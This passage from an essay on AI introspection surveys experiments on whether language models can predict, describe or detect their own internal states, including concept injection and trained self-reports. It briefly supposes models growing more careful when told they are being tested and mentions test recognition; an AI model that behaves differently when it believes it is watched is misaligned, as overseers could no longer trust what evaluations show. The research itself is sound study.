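Researchers could test whether language models apply facts to themselves by giving Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o the same prompt, with a notice that Llama 3.1 is being tested today while GPT-4o is serving customers. They would then swap the names and repeat the experiment. If each model became more careful only when the notice named it as the one being tested, the same words would have opposite effects on the two models, so cues in the wording couldn't explain the difference. This would show that the models had applied a fact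 to themselves, but not that they can think about their beliefs.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Reading about itself won't help a model much to predict its own answers, because nobody has written down how it would complete a particular sentence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as whether their reply to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models on a record of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. The models had no such success on more complex tasks.

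Llama therefore seems to have had information about itself that GPT-4o lacked. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get this information by simulating itself, as in the example of the otter. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who sees only the prompt doesn't have the simulated answer, yet the model gets it by ordinary processing and not by representing that processing. Similarly, Evans finds out what he believes about a third world war by thinking about the war.

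*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, under which a model introspects only if its reports about itself are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. The limit on computing makes sense because an outsider with a copy of the model could always run the copy and see what it says.

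In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe their own general tendencies. They trained a model to choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions, and kept words such as "risk" out of the training examples. When they later asked the model to describe itself, it described itself as inclined to take risks. Models they had trained to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure. The prompts contained no examples of the models' behaviour, so the models weren't inferring the pattern from a transcript.

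It isn't clear how a language model could describe its own tendencies accurately without examining them. A model that has read a lot of fiction has probably learned that characters who always bet on long shots also describe themselves as bold. Training it to act like such a character might make it talk like one too. The same training would then shape both its choices and its description of itself, so the description could be accurate even if the model had never examined its own tendencies.

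*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of explanation much harder to defend. Singh and colleagues consider its finding the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom chose between things of one type, such as flats or refrigerators, that differed in five respects. For each person, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used them to generate the choices in the training examples.

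To see how this works, suppose that one buyer's weights are 80 for floor area and −50 for distance from the sea, and ignore the other three. Flat A scores 0.9 for area and 0.8 for distance, while flat B scores 0.5 and 0.1. The totals are:

- Flat A: 80 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.8 = 32
- Flat B: 80 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.1 = 35

The buyer therefore takes B. The models saw 5,000 choices of this sort but never the weights. Their own later choices followed the weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.) The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how much they had weighted each feature. Their answers correlated with the weights that guided their choices at 0.54 and 0.50.

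Further training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for types of choice this training hadn't covered. It also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had deliberately given them, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

The models couldn't have guessed the weights from what buyers usually like, because the weights were random. Versions of the models without this training gave answers that bore almost no relation to the weights. But as Plunkett and colleagues recognise, the training might have stored a fact about the preference, such as "I care a lot about the sea when I choose for this buyer", alongside the preference itself. The models would then be recalling a fact about a lasting disposition, just as a person can know that she is impatient without noticing her impatience at any particular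 moment.

### Injecting a concept

To find out whether a model can notice what is happening inside it at a particular moment, researchers change its internal states and leave the text alone. A model's hidden state for each piece of text is a vector, or list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. To get a vector for "apple", researchers can run the model on a sentence such as "Tell me about apples", record the vector in one layer, and subtract the average vector for many other words. The result, *v*, is roughly what distinguishes apples from everything else. While the model is processing some other text, the researchers replace one of its vectors, *h*, with

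*h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. If *α* is too large, the model's output can become unintelligible.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds in this way, and asked whether they noticed any. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. The models hardly ever reported an injection when there was none. That success rate is low, but the prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't have got the answer by reading it. Some models also reported the injection before they had written anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own odd output.

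In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word. If they are right, the model is less like someone who notices she is thinking about apples than like someone who feels ill and misidentifies the cause.

### Two conditions for introspection

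Singh and colleagues accept that models sometimes detect injections, and ask whether this detection meets the two conditions in their definition of introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that no one could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a state that represents another of the model's states.

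Some experiments don't even establish privileged access. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They trained a classifier to detect from the model's hidden states whether a sentence described something wrong, and used its output to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing examples from each group, the model could often assign a new sentence to the right group. But it could have done this just by detecting that one group was about bad behaviour. When Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled labels, so that the groups were unrelated to right and wrong, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

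Concept injection avoids this problem, since the text stays the same. But whenever Lindsey injected a concept, the model's state was also unusual, so a model that could only detect unusual states would have given the same answers. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing and began the prompt with instructions such as "You can't stop thinking about" a certain word. They then asked the model whether someone had injected a thought. It reported an injection this often:

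| What the researchers did | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Injected a concept | 11% | 36% |
| Only added the obsessive instructions | 49% | 33% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after the instructions as after a real injection. But the model could only answer "injection" or "no injection", and "injection" might be a reasonable answer after a page of instructions to think about olives. The result is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it first appears.

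The researchers therefore ran another version in which the model could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. After a real injection, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" 40% of the time and "manipulated prompt" 38% of the time in one form of this test. After the obsessive instructions, it gave the right answer only 28% of the time, and said that nothing had happened 55% of the time. It could have answered correctly by reading the prompt, so its mistakes may reflect a poor understanding of the task more than a failure of introspection. Either way, its answers are poor evidence that it can tell when someone has changed its internal states. Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the models can't introspect.

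A model could get a perfect score without meeting their second condition. Suppose that injections make a vector unusually long, and the model has a mechanism that makes it write "something altered my activations" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal states. But the mechanism might respond to the change without representing it, just as the heat sensor that switches off the harbour program's light responds to a fault in the program's computer without representing the fault. Carruthers similarly explained the monkeys' choices by weak beliefs rather than by thoughts about weak beliefs.

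Singh and colleagues suggest what would be better evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal". The state should respond to many kinds of abnormality, including those in which the vectors have their usual length. The model should also use the state for something besides answering the experimenter, such as lowering its confidence in its conclusions. The harbour program used its note about the broken camera in this way when it removed that camera's contribution from an estimate.

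### Finding where the change happened

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replies to part of this criticism. Three small models were each given a list of ten words, with a concept injected at one of the words or at none. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Picking a position at random would give 10%. When there was no injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

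Random vectors of the same relative strength did not work as well as concepts, so the models weren't sensitive to just any disturbance. With random vectors, the models found the right position at most 7% of the time, and they named a position no more often than they did without any injection. The researchers also replaced one of the ten words in the prompt with the concept's name, without injecting anything. The models rarely picked out that word, so they weren't just looking for a word that seemed out of place.

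These results count against the simplest version of the view that models only detect anomalies. However, the comparison favours the concepts, because Zou and colleagues first searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best and didn't select the random vectors in this way. A detector can also be selective without being introspective, just as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke and not to noise without representing its own sensor.

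The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that produce the answer. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, by replacing the output of some heads with what the same heads had produced in a different run. They found two groups:

- Gate heads, in the middle layers, influence *whether* the model reports an injection. When the researchers gave 32 of these heads the values they had without an injection, Gemma-3-12B's "none" answers in trials with an injection rose from 24% to 81%.
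- Router heads, of which each model has only one or two in a later layer, influence *which* position it reports. When the gate heads had values from an injection at one word and the router heads from an injection at another, Gemma named the router heads' word 40% of the time and the gate heads' word 5% of the time.

Zou and colleagues argue that the information about the position doesn't go straight into the answer, since the gate heads can suppress it. They take this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. But the harbour program could have one routine that decides whether any ship is adrift and another that works out which one. Switching off the first would stop the program from naming a ship, and both routines would still be about ships. Finding two stages shows how the model produces its report, which is an advance on judging from the report alone, but neither stage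 has to represent a state of the model *as* a state.

### Training a model to report on itself

Researchers can train a model to report on its own workings instead of looking for introspection in existing models. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) used models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router in each layer picks a few experts to process each piece of text. Users can't see these choices, but anyone with access to the model's calculations can check them. Researchers can therefore ask the model "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the word 'cat'?" and mark its answer right or wrong.

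Geiping's main model had 32 experts per layer, so guessing which expert a layer used for a word would be right about 3% of the time. Always naming the expert that the layer used most often for that word would be right 19% of the time. A model that he trained only on this type of question was right 70.5% of the time, and 62.5% of the time on questions where the most common expert was the wrong answer, so it had learned more than which expert usually handles a word. The training also changed the model's routing, but its answers mostly changed to match, because Geiping always took the correct answers from the model's current state.

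Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, our sense of posture, and distinguishes it from introspection. An arm has a position whether or not its owner reports it, and other people can check that position. He thinks philosophers have good reasons to doubt that introspection works this way. His definition of proprioception doesn't require the model to have a special state for monitoring its other states, so his results don't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition and aren't meant to.

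He also tested the trained model on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The model attributed human characteristics to itself less often than before, and may have become slightly better at recognising tests, although it was trained only on questions about routing. These changes were small, and they do not show that the model used its new ability to answer the dataset's questions.

It is uncertain whether the model reads the router's choice directly or infers what it probably was. When two experts are almost tied, rounding errors can decide between them, and these errors depend on whether the model is processing one text or several at once. The trained model usually named one of the two experts, but it couldn't identify which one the router had picked that time. It may be able to read the router's scores only roughly, or it may not read them at all.

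Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report simple internal signals, such as how active a single artificial neuron was at a given word. Then they changed the neuron's activity while the model was running and checked whether the report changed too. After ordinary training, the reports were very accurate for natural values. But for neurons in late layers, the reports bore no relation to the altered values unless the word came right before the request for a report. The model must have been estimating the neuron's activity from something else that varied with it. Testing the reports only on natural values would not have revealed this.

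Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. It decreased considerably when they altered the signals during training and rewarded the model for reporting the altered values. The reports then depended much more on the neuron itself and were more accurate for unfamiliar kinds of text. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that the model represents its states as its own.

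Geiping ran a similar check by changing his model's routing from outside. The reports mostly stayed above chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one, the change the model would be least able to guess. So his model may also have succeeded partly by estimating well.

### Reasons without introspection

Suppose a language model fails all of these tests, so it can't tell when someone injects a concept, which expert it used, or how active a neuron was. The harbour pilot wouldn't do much better. She can't say which part of her visual cortex was most active when she saw the carrier, and if someone stimulated her brain so that she thought of apples, she would probably think she was hungry. Nobody would conclude from this that she had no reason to believe the channel was blocked.

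A model can lack introspection and still have reasons, if it has beliefs at all, because having reasons depends on how those beliefs respond to evidence. If a professor's opinion sways a model only when the opinion bears on the question, the model is treating it like a reason, whether or not it can report doing so. The models that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied responded to false claims in the prompt in a somewhat similar way, though there is no good evidence that they could monitor these responses.

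Marcus would object that nobody can believe something without knowing that she believes it. But he means knowledge of *what* one believes, which questions about experts, neurons and injected vectors don't test. Passing or failing them therefore doesn't determine whether a model meets his requirement.

A model can also use information about its situation without representing its beliefs. Suppose the port uses a language model to advise ferries. The model reads in its instructions that its tide tables end in June and that it is now October, so it looks up the latest table before answering. It has taken account of its own circumstances, and may even have represented itself as the system with the old tables. But it didn't have to think "my belief about high water may be false", because "the time of high water may have changed" leads to the same action. It would need to think about its own conclusions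 if it read that models of its type often make mistakes in subtraction. That information gives only some systems a reason to doubt what they have worked out, as does the news that a certain computer is overheating.

Successful introspection wouldn't be enough for a model to have reasons, either. A model might name its experts perfectly and still choose answer A just because the letter was in the prompt. Following Brandom, Fenoglio (2026) thinks in *Asymmetric Communication* that no behaviour, not even accurate reports of its own states, could show that a model has a place in the practice of making commitments and answering for them. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. If he is right, better introspection wouldn't bring a model any closer to *giving* reasons in this sense. But a fourteen-month-old can't take part in that practice either, and she still seems to *have*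 a reason to look under the blanket.
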